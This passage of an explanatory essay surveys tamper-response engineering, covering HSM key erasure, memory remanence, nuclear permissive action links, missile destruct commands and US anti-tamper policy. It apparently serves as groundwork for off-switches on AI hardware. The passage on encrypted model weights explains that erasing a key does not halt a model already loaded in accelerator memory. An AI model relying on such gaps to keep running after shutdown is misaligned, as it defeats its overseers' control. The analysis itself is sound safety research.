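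Finally, the device must not leave decrypted data in working memory. A module can erase its master key and still have the data key in a processor register, or a readable page of the data in main memory. Tampering with a 4758 destroyed the contents of its main memory along with the battery-backed secrets. Weingart describes a similar design with additional circuits that ensured the processor and key registers also lost their contents.

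### Traces that outlast the power

Volatile memory retains traces of its contents for a time after losing power. These traces are called remanence, and cold makes them last longer. *Tamper Resistance* reports that below about −20 °C, static RAM, the type HSMs use for keys, can hold its contents without power for several seconds, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Weingart says that this effect begins just below freezing and lasts anywhere from seconds to hours. The two accounts differ too much for a designer to rely safely on either.

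Ordinary computers have the same weakness. In 2008 Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that people with physical access to a PC or phone could often recover its encryption keys from dynamic RAM, its main memory, after interrupting the power. Modern machines still use this kind of memory, which keeps its contents for several seconds after the power is cut, even without cooling. Encrypting the disk did not help as long as the key was in main memory.

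Overwriting still erases chilled memory, but after a power cut the data remains until its traces fade. According to Weingart, radiation can fix the contents so firmly that neither method removes them. The temperature and radiation alarms therefore have to trigger the erasure before the memory is cold enough or irradiated enough to keep the key.

Age can have a similar effect. *Tamper Resistance* describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. When it was switched on again, about 90% of the relevant memory bits took on the values of the old keys. Weingart recommends regularly scrambling or inverting long-lived secrets so that no memory cell holds the same value for years.

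Whether 90% is enough depends partly on the key's length. The Data Encryption Standard, the cipher banks usually used in the early decades of HSMs, has a 56-bit key. If the errors are random, about six of those bits would be wrong. There are about 37 million ways to choose up to six bits out of 56, few enough for a computer to try them all quickly. With a 256-bit key, about 26 bits would be wrong, and there would be around 2¹¹⁸ combinations, far too many to try. Even a long key may not be safe, though, because a second copy or other values computed from the key may remain in the same memory and narrow the search.

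The percentage may also differ greatly in a newer chip. Anderson writes in *Tamper Resistance* that remanence seems to have grown longer as memory cells have shrunk, and that it varies unpredictably even within one product line. A module may pass a remanence test with one batch of chips and fail with chips of the same make bought a year later. Memory manufacturers sell chips on how well they hold data, so they have little reason to control how quickly the data fade. An HSM maker therefore has to test each new batch, preferably across the range of temperatures that don't trigger the module's alarms.

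Flash memory can also retain traces. In 2005 Cambridge researcher Sergei Skorobogatov recovered data from microcontroller flash memory that had been erased several times. This is another reason, besides the shortage of power during an attack, to store only encrypted data in flash.

### The race against the intruder

The response succeeds if the secrets are gone before anyone can read them. In terms of time, the requirement is

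*t*(detect) + *t*(erase) + *t*(fade) < *t*(reach),

where *t*(reach) is the time the intruder needs to get from the first detectable disturbance to the memory. The fading time is close to zero after a successful overwrite. After a power cut it is the remanence time, which may be several seconds or, in the cold, much longer.

Detection can take longer than erasure. Staat and colleagues' laboratory system needed 2.5 seconds to reach a decision, so erasing the key a thousand times faster would make no practical difference to the total response time. Detecting a broken loop of wire requires no averaging, so the alarm can follow almost at once.

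The intruder usually needs much longer than any of this. Someone cutting through hard epoxy by hand may work for hours, and the mesh has to detect the intrusion only once. Weingart's worst case is an explosive cutting charge, whose jet can approach 25,000 feet (7.6 kilometers) per second. At that speed it would cross a module 5 centimeters thick in about 7 millionths of a second. The 4758's main processor, running at 66 megahertz, would have completed about 430 clock cycles in that time, so software would have had little chance to respond.

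Weingart warns that such a charge could disable the erasing circuit before it acted, which might leave the attacker between a few seconds and a minute before the memory faded. He gives no example of a module lost this way. Volatile memory is a useful fallback in such an attack because its contents still disappear if both the erasing circuit and the power supply are destroyed. They disappear more slowly than the designer intended, but flash would keep them indefinitely.

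### Destroying the memory itself

Weingart considers physical destruction the only completely reliable way to erase data, because a sufficiently well-equipped laboratory might recover something from almost any medium that had only been erased. *Tamper Resistance* describes military devices whose makers seal memory chips in steel cans with thermite, a mixture that burns hot enough to melt metal. They calculate the charge precisely so that it ruins the chip without releasing gas from the can. Weingart adds that the destruction might barely show on the surface of a metal package.

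The key hierarchy makes physical destruction easier too. A thermite charge large enough to destroy one chip can make terabytes of data unreadable if that chip holds the only master key. But like electronic erasure, it doesn't affect a backup key in a safe or decrypted data in another chip.

An HSM that has erased its keys after a false alarm may still be in working order, and the bank's custodians can reload it, whereas a device that has burned its memory needs at least a new part. In the earlier example of 100,000 devices with 100 false alarms a year, electronic erasure would mean 100 visits by the custodians, and destruction 100 repairs or replacements. The incendiary charge also has to survive shipping without going off and work over the whole military temperature range, and it adds weight and cost. For these reasons, Weingart says, designers generally reserve destruction for the most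 sensitive uses.

Crews sometimes destroy whole weapons or vehicles, but that is a separate matter because somebody has to decide to do it. A thermite charge wired to a tamper sensor goes off automatically, like the erasing circuit, and its sensor can be just as unreliable at detecting attacks.

### When the damage removes the key

An enclosure built as a PUF needs no erasing circuit or explosive while the power is off, because damage to the enclosure spoils the key. Remanence is also less of a concern, since only the secrets the device was using just before it shut down could leave traces.

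A conventional alarm erases the whole key whenever it detects an intrusion, even if only one track is broken. Damage to a PUF removes only part of the information from which the device derives the key, so the designer has to make sure that the missing part is too large for an intruder to guess.

Once the device has started, even a PUF cover like the one by Immler and colleagues relies on ordinary tamper detection and erasure, so it must again erase its secrets before an attacker reaches them. Recovery is also harder than with a conventional HSM. If a conventional module erases itself by mistake, custodians can load a new key, but they cannot restore the original measurements of a PUF enclosure with a hole in it.

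A PUF responds to damage but cannot receive commands, so the designer has to provide another way for an authorized person to stop an undamaged device, such as a command to erase the encrypted data or a permission that expires.

### What still runs after the key is gone

According to Dyer and colleagues, an attempt to replace the memory chips that held a 4758's programs would destroy the card's secrets. The damaged card "might still run the same application software", but it could no longer authenticate itself when it started, and its encrypted data would be unavailable.

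For many purposes, erasing a device's secret key is as good as stopping the device. Smith and Weingart give the example of an electronic wallet that stores a private key and a balance. Without the key, the wallet's program could still do arithmetic, but it could not prove to another wallet that its money was genuine. The wallet and a bank's HSM both need their keys for every transaction, so erasing the keys ends their useful work at once.

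Erasing a key does not by itself stop a program that uses the key only at startup. Suppose an AI system's weights are stored encrypted on a disk, and the machine decrypts them once and loads them into its accelerators' memory. If a tamper response then erases the key, nobody can load the weights from that disk again, but the loaded copy keeps producing output. To stop it, the response must also clear the accelerators' memory or cut their power, or the designer must have made the system need the key repeatedly while it runs. Otherwise the model could run for months after the key was erased, until somebody restarted the machine.

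## Nuclear weapon locks that disable the weapon when bypassed

Permissive action links (PALs) are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from being armed. The United States began installing them in the early 1960s. Their designers had to plan for a thief or a rebellious army unit with the weapon in hand and time to work on it. Because a nuclear weapon is idle until somebody arms it, a PAL never has to interrupt anything, unlike a switch for an AI model that is already running. The internal workings of PALs are secret, but much about their purpose and shortcomings is public.

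### A lock against allies

*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) notes that the US originally put PALs on missiles to stop allies from using the weapons, because it was placing more and more of them on foreign soil. In about 1960, an American inspection team visited airfields in Germany and Turkey. By one account, hazy in its details, the team found aircraft on the runway with nuclear weapons ready for use and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry said he would shoot the pilot for trying to take off without permission, Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

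Agnew's advice follows the same logic as erasing the keys in an HSM. Nobody on the airfield could have repaired the bomb, although another pilot could have replaced the first.

President Kennedy ordered stricter controls in 1962. By the Cuban missile crisis that October, some weapons had PALs, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission.

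PALs therefore protect the authority to use a weapon, whereas the Defense Department's anti-tamper policy protects the technology inside it.

### Picking and bypassing

Stein and Feaver (1987), in *Assuring control of nuclear weapons*, a short history of PALs published at Harvard, report that weapons designers recognized from the start that a bypass would be harder to prevent than picking. A designer can make a lock harder to pick by lengthening the code or allowing fewer guesses, and can calculate the benefit. To prevent a bypass, the designer has to think of every way around the lock, and no calculation shows when the list is complete.

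The earliest PALs were attachments to a weapon's electrical circuits, and designers saw that someone could wire around them fairly easily. They responded by burying the lock deep inside, so that reaching it meant taking the weapon apart. One designer compared bypassing such a lock to removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. (Chip researchers have a similar aim when they spread switch circuits through a whole chip.)

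Burying the lock slows a bypass, but a thief with a workshop may have plenty of time. According to Stein and Feaver, scientists at the Livermore laboratory decided in 1961 to look for a way to make the weapon unusable if anyone interfered with the lock, rather than attempt an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had demonstrated that this would work. Later designs added a protective skin around the lock or the entire weapon. Penetrating the skin causes damage that only the weapons plant can repair.

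These PALs used tamper response some twenty years before IBM's engineers wound wire around µABYSS. An attacker who bypasses one should end up with a weapon that doesn't work, unlike a car thief, who has a working car after bypassing the ignition.

### From four digits to twelve

The codes grew longer over the years, and the locks gained new functions.

| Lock | Code | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
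| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | Two people could each hold half of some codes |
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles, which the crew operated with a portable device |
| Category B | Four digits | For bombs; a crew could operate it from the cockpit, and later models limited the number of tries |
| Category C | Six digits | Limited tries; many histories leave this category out |
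| Category D | Six digits | Several valid codes, with others for training or for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Otherwise similar to Category D |

Elliott points out that the old combination locks allowed unlimited attempts. At a hypothetical rate of one guess per second, trying every possible code would take under three hours for four digits, about twelve days for six digits, and more than 30,000 years for twelve digits.

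A limit on tries makes even a short code hard to guess. If a lock allows *n* guesses and there are *N* possible codes, of which one is right, the chance of success is *n*/*N*. The real limits are not public, but with five guesses at a six-digit code the chance would be 5 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 200,000. A Category D switch could hold six codes, any of which unlocked the weapon, so that commanders could release different groups of weapons with a single message. With six valid codes, the chance rises to about 1 in 33,000. This added risk is small relative to the flexibility gained, and Category F's longer code more than offsets it.

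In the Category D and F weapons that Stein and Feaver describe, entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon until the plant reassembles it. A bank can reload an HSM in an afternoon, but a crew that enters too many wrong codes during a war loses its weapon for the rest of the war. Training codes reduce this danger a little by letting crews practice and get a useful response without handling the real code or unlocking anything.

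Limited tries and the protective skin respond automatically to an attack, but command disablement requires a person to decide to use it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, defines it as a feature that disables critical parts of the warhead when activated. It is the closest feature in a PAL-equipped weapon to an ordinary off-switch, and it suits a unit that is about to lose control of its weapons. Without such a feature, there can be few good options. During the generals' revolt against Charles de Gaulle, the French government reportedly had a nuclear device in Algeria detonated to keep it out of the rebels' hands.

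Every bomb and cruise missile in the US stockpile had a Category D or F lock by 2005, according to Elliott's table. The table lists the locks on ballistic missile warheads as unknown.

### Could a national laboratory get past one?

Stein and Feaver made the strongest published claim for PALs in 1987. They wrote that even someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical capability of a national laboratory was then believed to be unable to cause a detonation without the code. The claim covers only weapons with Category D and F locks. No public test supports or refutes it. The people best able to try such an attack work for the laboratories that design the weapons, and they don't publish the results.

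In Senate testimony thirty years later, Feaver (2017) again described PALs as making a weapon inert to a thief or an unauthorized user. Official language has been more cautious. Admiral Gerald Miller told a House subcommittee in 1976 that PALs reduce the probability of an unauthorized detonation. The Department of Defense defines use control as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, and its manual mentions only delay when describing coded devices such as PALs.

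These statements may not conflict, since the manual had to cover every kind of coded device and 1976 was early for the later categories. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to borrow the idea. Delay is enough for a weapon that soldiers will be trying to recover within hours, but it would not be enough for a device that sits for years in the building of an owner who wants to defeat it.

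There is also less public evidence for PALs than for HSMs. The Cambridge researchers who attacked IBM's 4758 worked outside IBM, could obtain the device, and were free to report both what they broke and what they could not. Nobody outside the weapons programs has had the same chance with a PAL. PALs may well be the stronger devices, since their designers had far more money than IBM did, but outsiders cannot verify this.

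Even if the claim is entirely correct, the lock protects the weapon only if the holder cannot rebuild it. A thief has no weapons plant. A government with its own plant might manage the repair, but it would have its own weapons and little need for a stolen one. The US was relaxed enough about such governments to offer PAL design details to other nuclear powers, approaching the Soviet Union as early as 1971. An AI company could recover much more easily than a thief because it employs engineers and can buy replacement machines. Unless somebody else controls the supply, disabling its hardware may only delay it by some weeks and make it pay for replacements.

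### Slow deployment

The US military resisted PALs for a long time. Elliott describes the underlying problem as a trade-off between securing a weapon and being able to use it. If a single headquarters holds all the codes, an enemy who destroys it or cuts its communications could make the whole stockpile useless. If the codes are held further down the chain of command, they are more likely to leak. The services eventually accepted the locks because they could then scatter their weapons in a crisis to protect them from attack and still keep control of them.

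In 1974, when two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey) fought each other, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs. Some of the two countries' commanders wanted those weapons. The Pentagon needed another two years to finish installing the locks, and many of them were old. Stein and Feaver report that in 1981 about half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe, the region that had prompted the whole effort, still had mechanical locks. Livermore had shown seventeen years earlier that a weapon could disable itself when somebody interfered with its lock.

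The navy resisted coded locks the longest. Its weapons were mostly at sea, where foreigners had no custody of them and thieves could hardly reach them, and a submarine might be unable to receive a code. It relied instead on procedures that required most of the crew to take part in a launch. A federal committee led by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick examined the question between 1990 and 1992 and recommended adding coded devices to missile submarines. The *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, finds compelling evidence that the Defense Department followed this recommendation. The department finished adding the devices in 1996 or 1997.

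### The code of eight zeros

The best-known story about these locks concerns Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the Air Force had kept their unlock code at 00000000 for some fifteen years because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one. The House Armed Services Committee later asked whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's answer: "A code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman.

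Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force documents. According to a crew technical manual in force in 1973, the eight code switches would be at zero "under normal conditions". The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code, only one for turning a switch that enabled the missiles. The first checklist to mention an unlock code dates from March 1978. Blair also quotes the 1977 official history of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles. SAC wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. To make that safe, it planned to remove the enabling code from the launch center and install a panel that needed a code sent from outside with the launch order.

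Blair is more convincing on the more important question of whether launch crews needed a code from someone else. If SAC had to remove the code from the launch center in 1977, the crews the lock was meant to restrain had everything they needed to open it before then. The Air Force's denial could still be literally true. The manual Blair quotes also mentions a "secure code" that the panel released when the crew turned the switch, so the Air Force may have meant that the zeros were only a switch setting and the real code was something else, though the crew could still open the lock without anyone else's code.

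Many retellings overstate what the story shows about PALs. Elliott notes that an eight-digit code fits none of the usual PAL categories, and the Department of Defense treats the coded system for launching land-based missiles as separate from the locks inside warheads. The lock in the story restrained a launch crew but would not have prevented the use of a stolen warhead. Air Force Global Strike Command, which now operates the missiles, says the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes that enable and launch a Minuteman III.

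### After the code has gone in

A PAL can prevent a weapon from being armed, but it cannot stop one that has already been launched or dropped. Crews can relock some weapons after entering the code if they still have them. On the B-1 bomber, ground procedures called for unlocking the PALs before an alert aircraft took off. A second coded system then prevented the crew from releasing the weapons without authorization.

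Bombers can also turn around. By 1958, the Air Force had a plan for its alert bombers to take off on warning but continue to their targets only if specifically instructed. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) cites a memorandum on this plan as one of the first known uses of "fail safe" in nuclear operations. A missile has no crew to wait for an instruction. Nobody can recall or redirect a US missile after launch, and deployed missiles carry no self-destruct mechanism (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016).

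Even just before launch, the ways of stopping a missile have sometimes been crude. Blair describes several occasions during the Cold War when instruments suggested that a missile might be about to launch by itself. A security team would park a truck on the silo lid, hoping the truck would fall in and crush the missile if the lid opened.

### The argument over a destruct command

Test missiles already carry the missing device. In November 2023 the Air Force used it to destroy an unarmed Minuteman III in flight after something went wrong, according to the Associated Press' *Air Force terminates missile test flight due to anomaly* (2023).

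SAC refused to put the same mechanism on operational missiles because the Soviets might learn to trigger it. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) quotes one of its commanders, General Thomas Power, who feared that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with the right knowledge "dud" the weapon. The objection is serious because an enemy who mastered the destruct command might disarm an entire missile force when its owner needed it, whereas a thief who learns the code of one PAL gains only one weapon. Even a suspicion that this was possible could weaken deterrence.

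*Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) makes the fullest case for accepting the risk. Frankel, a physicist, begins with a 1971 agreement between the US and the Soviet Union. If an accident or unauthorized act involving a nuclear weapon threatens to start a war, the country responsible must "make every effort" to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel searched archives and consulted former officials but found no official study of how the US would do this after a launch.

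Frankel would guard against enemy guessing with the same kind of limited-try lockout that a PAL uses. A code of 32 binary digits has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the missile accepted 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of guessing the code would be about 1 in 43 million. To guard against spies, he proposes changing the codes regularly and storing them at separate sites, so that no single theft could disarm much of the force. He would also split some codes so that assembling one would require parts from two or more sites.

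Frankel concedes that none of this eliminates the risk of espionage, and McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. Frankel therefore adds a second command that permanently disables the destruct mechanism. Leaders who had irrevocably decided on war would send it, making a stolen destruct code useless. If an enemy sent this second command first, the missiles would merely be as they are now, with no way to stop them. The second command must reach the missiles before an enemy uses a stolen code, so the plan works best when leaders have time to prepare.

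The arithmetic about guessing is sound, but a capable enemy would probably try another method. The Cambridge group, for example, extracted keys from HSMs using permitted commands. Allen and Levin, a retired Marine general and a technology executive, want an abort command in Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman. They argue that engineers can now secure a radio link far better than they could when SAC made its decision, but they acknowledge that they are assuming nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics.

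A destruct command would also affect the decision to launch. Frankel observes that it would give leaders about 20 more minutes, while the missiles were in the air, to find out whether a reported attack was real. That could let them undo a mistaken launch, but it could also tempt them to launch sooner. Frankel considers such brinkmanship unrealistic, given how leaders had behaved over the previous 40 years. Even after a destruct command, a country that sees a missile coming may retaliate unless it can confirm that the missile is gone. Frankel therefore rejects relying only on quietly disarming the warhead, although that would be the cheapest method.

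Defenders of the present arrangement rely on the controls before launch. According to the Arms Control Association, the Air Force sends teams to look for ways to cause an unauthorized launch, and its software rules make it far easier to block a launch than to permit one. These controls are a good reason to think an unauthorized launch is unlikely, but they don't help if the president gives a valid order because of a false warning, which is when a destruct command would be most valuable.

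The government has studied the question since Frankel wrote. Kirkpatrick's committee considered five options for destroying weapons after launch, but according to NTI, little is publicly known about what the committee recommended or whether anyone acted on its recommendations. A second review of US nuclear safeguards ended in 2024. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that Congress had not yet heard the results, but NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* reports that Congress has received a briefing. The government has not said publicly whether that review reconsidered the destruct command.

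## Protecting military technology that may be captured

Most weapons have no coded lock like a PAL, and when the US loses an ordinary missile or radar, the Defense Department also has to worry that someone will take it apart to learn how it works. An opponent who understands a weapon can copy it or find a way to defeat it. In 1999 the department told the military services to protect their most important technology against reverse engineering. Weapons leave US control through theft, battlefield losses and accidents on routine missions. They also leave through exports and joint development with allies, which the department encourages partly to reduce the cost of each weapon.

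GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a review by the agency that audits the government for Congress, says this anti-tamper policy aims to delay or discourage reverse engineering, and that the techniques will not prevent it. Delay is a sensible goal for technology that will be out of date in ten years, but even if the protection delayed reverse engineering of a captured launcher, the captors could still fire it at its former owners.

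The policy is still useful evidence because it required ordinary engineering programs to protect their systems against tampering. HSMs and PALs were built by specialists whose whole job was protection. If a law required tamper-resistant off-switches in AI hardware, much of the work would probably fall to engineers whose main job was building something else, as it did under this policy.

### What the policy asks for

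The program manager, who runs a weapon's development and answers for its budget and schedule, is responsible for the work. The manager first decides whether the weapon contains any critical technology. Under the department's handbook, a technology is critical if its compromise would make the weapon less effective in combat, shorten its useful combat life, or significantly change the program's direction. If the manager finds none, the process ends.

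Otherwise, the manager asks the intelligence services who might get hold of the technology and whether those people could reverse engineer it, then chooses protections. Most of the techniques are secret. The public examples, which a program can combine, are encrypted software and a thin opaque coating that is hard to remove from a chip without ruining it. A team drawn from across the department then checks the result, and the manager records the decisions in a classified annex to the program's protection plan.

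In 2001 the Department of Defense put the Air Force in charge of its anti-tamper policy. Two years later, GAO found that the responsible office had two full-time staff and a budget of about $8 million a year, which also had to pay for research into new techniques.

### Four hundred critical technologies, or fifty

GAO spoke to officials from 17 programs in 2003. The department had suggested some of the programs because they had experience with the policy, and GAO found the others. Twelve programs reported critical technologies, and GAO studied six of those in depth, choosing them for variety and for their exposure to capture. The findings therefore describe problems in real programs but can't show how common those problems were.

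The first problem was that officials could not agree on what to protect. One manager listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another manager called an entire system one critical technology, which the agency split into about 15. In a third case, two services used the same technology, but only one protected it. An opponent can study the unprotected version and apply the knowledge to both.

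One manager said a weapon needed no protection because none of its critical technology was classified, but the policy also covers unclassified technology. The program office estimated that it had already lost 30 systems in military operations, and the department had reported that someone was trying to reverse engineer the technology.

Some of this disagreement is unavoidable with such a broad definition. But the manager who decided whether a technology was critical also had to find the money to protect it, usually without extra funding, which gave even an honest manager a reason to list fewer technologies. The auditors found that no organization could see every program's choices, so nobody was well placed to notice if managers left critical technologies off their lists.

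### The price of adding protection

The auditors collected these figures from programs they did not name:

| Program | Cost of protection | Effect on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to an existing system | $31 million, a 10% rise in total unit cost | None reported |
| Program short of money | $56 million, a 10% budget increase | Work waiting for separate funding |
| Program with a contract in place | $12.5 million, plus perhaps $3,372 per unit | Contributed to a six-month delay |
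| Program that might be exported | $87 million for two technologies | Possibly five years to apply |
| International program | Contractor still preparing an estimate | 60 days lost waiting for the estimate |

Most of these cost figures are estimates, and officials admitted they had trouble separating anti-tamper costs from the rest of a program. The third program's contractor originally asked for $35 million. The price fell to $12.5 million partly because the program office turned down some proposed techniques, so the program also got less protection.

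In that program, design, installation and testing cost $12.5 million, and the recurring charge was $3,372 per unit. The department would have to buy about 3,700 units before the recurring charges added up to as much. The program hoping to export its system expected to spend half of its $87 million on tests. In these cases, much of the expense of anti-tamper protection came from working out how to add it to a particular design without breaking the design.

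Protective coatings made systems malfunction in two programs. In the first, the team applying the coating did not coordinate with the teams working on other parts of the system. Nobody discovered the malfunction until just before production, and the program needed a temporary waiver to run an early test without the coating. The second program tried a general-purpose coating and, when that caused malfunctions, asked a national laboratory for help. The laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a coating that worked, along with other protections.

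A third program needed a technique for miniaturized parts that was due in 2002 but had slipped to 2006. In the meantime, American personnel would lock the equipment in a guarded room whenever it was abroad. This depended on guards, as security had when the inspectors met the sentry with a carbine in about 1960. Defense officials acknowledged that it could be less reliable than protection built into the device.

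### How much protection is enough

For *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), GAO followed up with 14 program offices. Auditors put a structured set of questions to the seven that were considering or applying anti-tamper protection. The other seven were not on the department's lists of such programs, so the auditors also heard from offices that the first review might have missed.

Managers still disagreed about which technology was critical. One Air Force office had spent two years on its list of what was critical. The Navy had started a database so that programs could compare their choices, but the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency were not contributing to it. The agency's information was too secret to store there.

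The review also found problems at the later steps. Some programs received conflicting intelligence reports, typically about whether a foreign country could reverse engineer the technology. The Defense Intelligence Agency group that assessed such threats completed no assessments for about six months in 2006, and one office waited six to nine months for its assessment.

Four of five programs that had reached the stage of choosing protections had difficulty judging how much was enough. They had no model for comparing the strength of different techniques and no tool for estimating the cost. Managers had no way to calculate how many months a coating would delay a foreign laboratory, whereas the designer of a PAL can calculate the odds of guessing a code. One office decided that following the National Security Agency's hundreds of rules for protecting information should be enough. Department officials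 told the auditors that information protection and anti-tamper requirements overlap, but that meeting one set does not guarantee meeting the other.

### What the department changed

The department accepted four of the five recommendations from 2004. The fifth, a central review by technical experts of what each program called critical, would have dealt most directly with the disagreements. The department accepted it only in part and offered a standardized process instead. In 2008 it agreed to give managers more tools but refused to have its acquisition chief issue department-wide direction, saying its intelligence chief was already updating the relevant directive.

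GAO eventually marked three of the 2004 recommendations as implemented because a July 2008 instruction assigned people to do the recommended work, including setting up a database and identifying critical information early. It closed the other two as not implemented. The department had paid for one study of how well anti-tamper techniques worked but did not keep monitoring them, and it never produced a business case showing whether the anti-tamper office had enough staff and money.

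Both recommendations from 2008 also count as implemented, although the manual meant to explain the policy was still unfinished at the time and due in October 2013. These verdicts are evidence that the department wrote rules and ran courses, but only weak evidence that weapons became harder to take apart.

The department replaced the 1999 memorandum with a formal directive in September 2015. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015) broadens the aim slightly, to "prevent or delay" the exploitation of critical information, and also covers attempts to alter a weapon. It requires evaluations independent of the program. Before a weapon is exported, officials must confirm that it meets its anti-tamper requirements. The latest amendment, from December 2020, only moved responsibility to a different under secretary. The Department of War's *DoW Directives*, the official list under the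 department's new name, includes changes to other directives as late as June 2026 but still shows the 2020 version of this one.

Independent evaluation may be the most valuable of these requirements. In 2018 a separate congressional audit of weapon cybersecurity found that the department's testers had routinely discovered serious vulnerabilities in weapons under development, and had taken control of some systems with fairly simple tools. Program officials still believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. The testers attacked software and networks, so the tests provide little evidence about coatings or sensors, but the results suggest that a builder's confidence in a protection is a poor guide to whether it works.

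### USS Pueblo, 1968

Anti-tamper protection is meant to work without anyone present. The US military has instead protected much of its secret equipment by relying on crews to destroy it before capture. The crew of the Pueblo, a Navy intelligence ship on its first patrol, had to try this off North Korea on January 23, 1968.

NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment* uses interviews with the crew, whom North Korea held for eleven months, to reconstruct their attempt to destroy classified material. The order to prepare for destruction came fairly early, but the crew did not start destroying material until the North Koreans opened fire, 20 to 40 minutes before they boarded. The crew burned papers in two or three trash cans in a passageway. They also packed documents into weighted bags to sink them, and when the bags ran out, they used laundry bags and mattress covers. They threw only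 one bag overboard. NSA estimated that North Korea obtained 50 to 80 percent of the classified documents, depending on how many torn pages it could piece together.

The crew destroyed even less of the equipment, damaging only about 5 percent of it beyond repair. They had few axes and sledgehammers and little room to swing them. Their blows wrecked the front panels but did little damage to the components inside. The bent panels also jammed the equipment in its racks, so the crew could not pull it out to destroy it. Spare parts and repair manuals survived intact.

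Much of what North Korea captured on the USS Pueblo should not have been aboard. The ship carried four cipher machines that it had no keys to operate. It also had old keys from November and December 1967, although Navy rules required the crew to destroy each month's keys by the middle of the next month. Officials ashore assumed the crew had destroyed them, so nobody checked which messages from those months the capture had exposed.

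NSA was much less worried about the Pueblo's cipher machines than about the documents. Its analysts rated the threat to American communications from losing the machines as between zero and minimal, because an enemy would still need the current keys, and the Navy stopped using the captured keys the next day. Other officials were more worried. DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)*, a military history note, quotes an evaluation that called the probable loss of the machines' logic "a major intelligence coup without parallel in modern history".

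NSA's reasoning that a captured machine was useless without its key held only as long as the keys stayed secret. But John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had begun spying for the Soviet Union in 1967 and sold it keys, among other things, until his arrest in 1985.

### An EP-3 at Hainan, 2001

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter struck a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its pilot regained control and landed at a Chinese military airfield on the island of Hainan. According to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017), the plane landed about 40 minutes after the collision. The 24 people aboard spent much of that time preparing to bail out or come down in the sea. A crew member recalled that the crew started destroying things once the pilot had decided to land, about 20 minutes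 before touchdown.

The emergency plan told the crew to shred papers or throw them out, and to destroy equipment with an ax, but there was no shredder, and the fire ax was dull and its handle too short. People tore up documents by hand, stretched tapes until they snapped, and stamped on laptops, which doesn't reliably destroy the data on a hard drive. One man battered equipment with a heavy case, probably the metal box that held cryptographic keys, until the case burst open and scattered its contents around the cabin. As on the Pueblo, the crew smashed what they could see. They ruined the screens and controls of the signals-collection equipment but left the tuners and processors, which mattered most.

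A joint Navy and NSA team investigated the loss. Its report, which The Intercept published as *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017), rates the damage as low for the lost cryptographic material and medium for tactical signals intelligence (the interception of an opponent's military communications and radar). The team attributed the difference to design. Engineers build American cipher devices on the assumption that an enemy will capture them, and the keys normally change every day. The makers and users of the interception equipment had assumed that somebody would protect or destroy it before an enemy could capture it.

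The crew threw most of the keys out of the aircraft and erased the cipher devices' memory. Sixteen keys remained aboard, but within 15 hours of the landing, people elsewhere had replaced every exposed key except a worldwide one for authenticating GPS data. That key had 250,000 users, and replacing it took nearly two weeks.

People had to erase the devices by hand, so this did not test automatic tamper response. But the same frightened crew that could not demolish a computer did erase a memory, presumably because erasing is quick and needs no ax. Replacing the keys was even more robust, since it did not depend on anyone aboard.

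The investigations differ on whether the crew could have done better. The joint team concluded that there was enough time to jettison all the sensitive material and that poor training was the main cause of the losses. Only one person aboard had taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. The Navy's investigation, as CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets* reports, emphasized that the crew was probably still in shock and had very little time. It found no fault with them but recommended regular drills. Both accounts are plausible. Twenty minutes is long enough to jettison the material if everyone already knows what to throw out, but this crew had no complete inventory of it. After 33 years, the Navy had still not fixed the problems with training, tools and excess material that NSA had found in the Pueblo case.

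### How the evidence became public

The NSA kept its assessment of the Pueblo secret until 2012, when it released a copy with deletions after a Freedom of Information request. A similar request produced a censored copy of the Navy's EP-3 investigation. The fuller joint report is public only because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it. Congress ordered the two anti-tamper reviews, but the auditors withheld the names of the programs. The 2008 review states that the auditors did not evaluate whether any program's protection was sufficient.

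Successful protection leaves much less of a public record than failure does. A foreign laboratory that ruins a captured chip has no reason to announce it, and the US may never find out. If American intelligence does learn of it, publishing that would help the laboratory work out what to try differently. Some of the worst failures also stay secret. North Korea publicized other secret documents from the Pueblo but never displayed the cipher material, and NSA took this as a sign that the North Koreans understood what they had.

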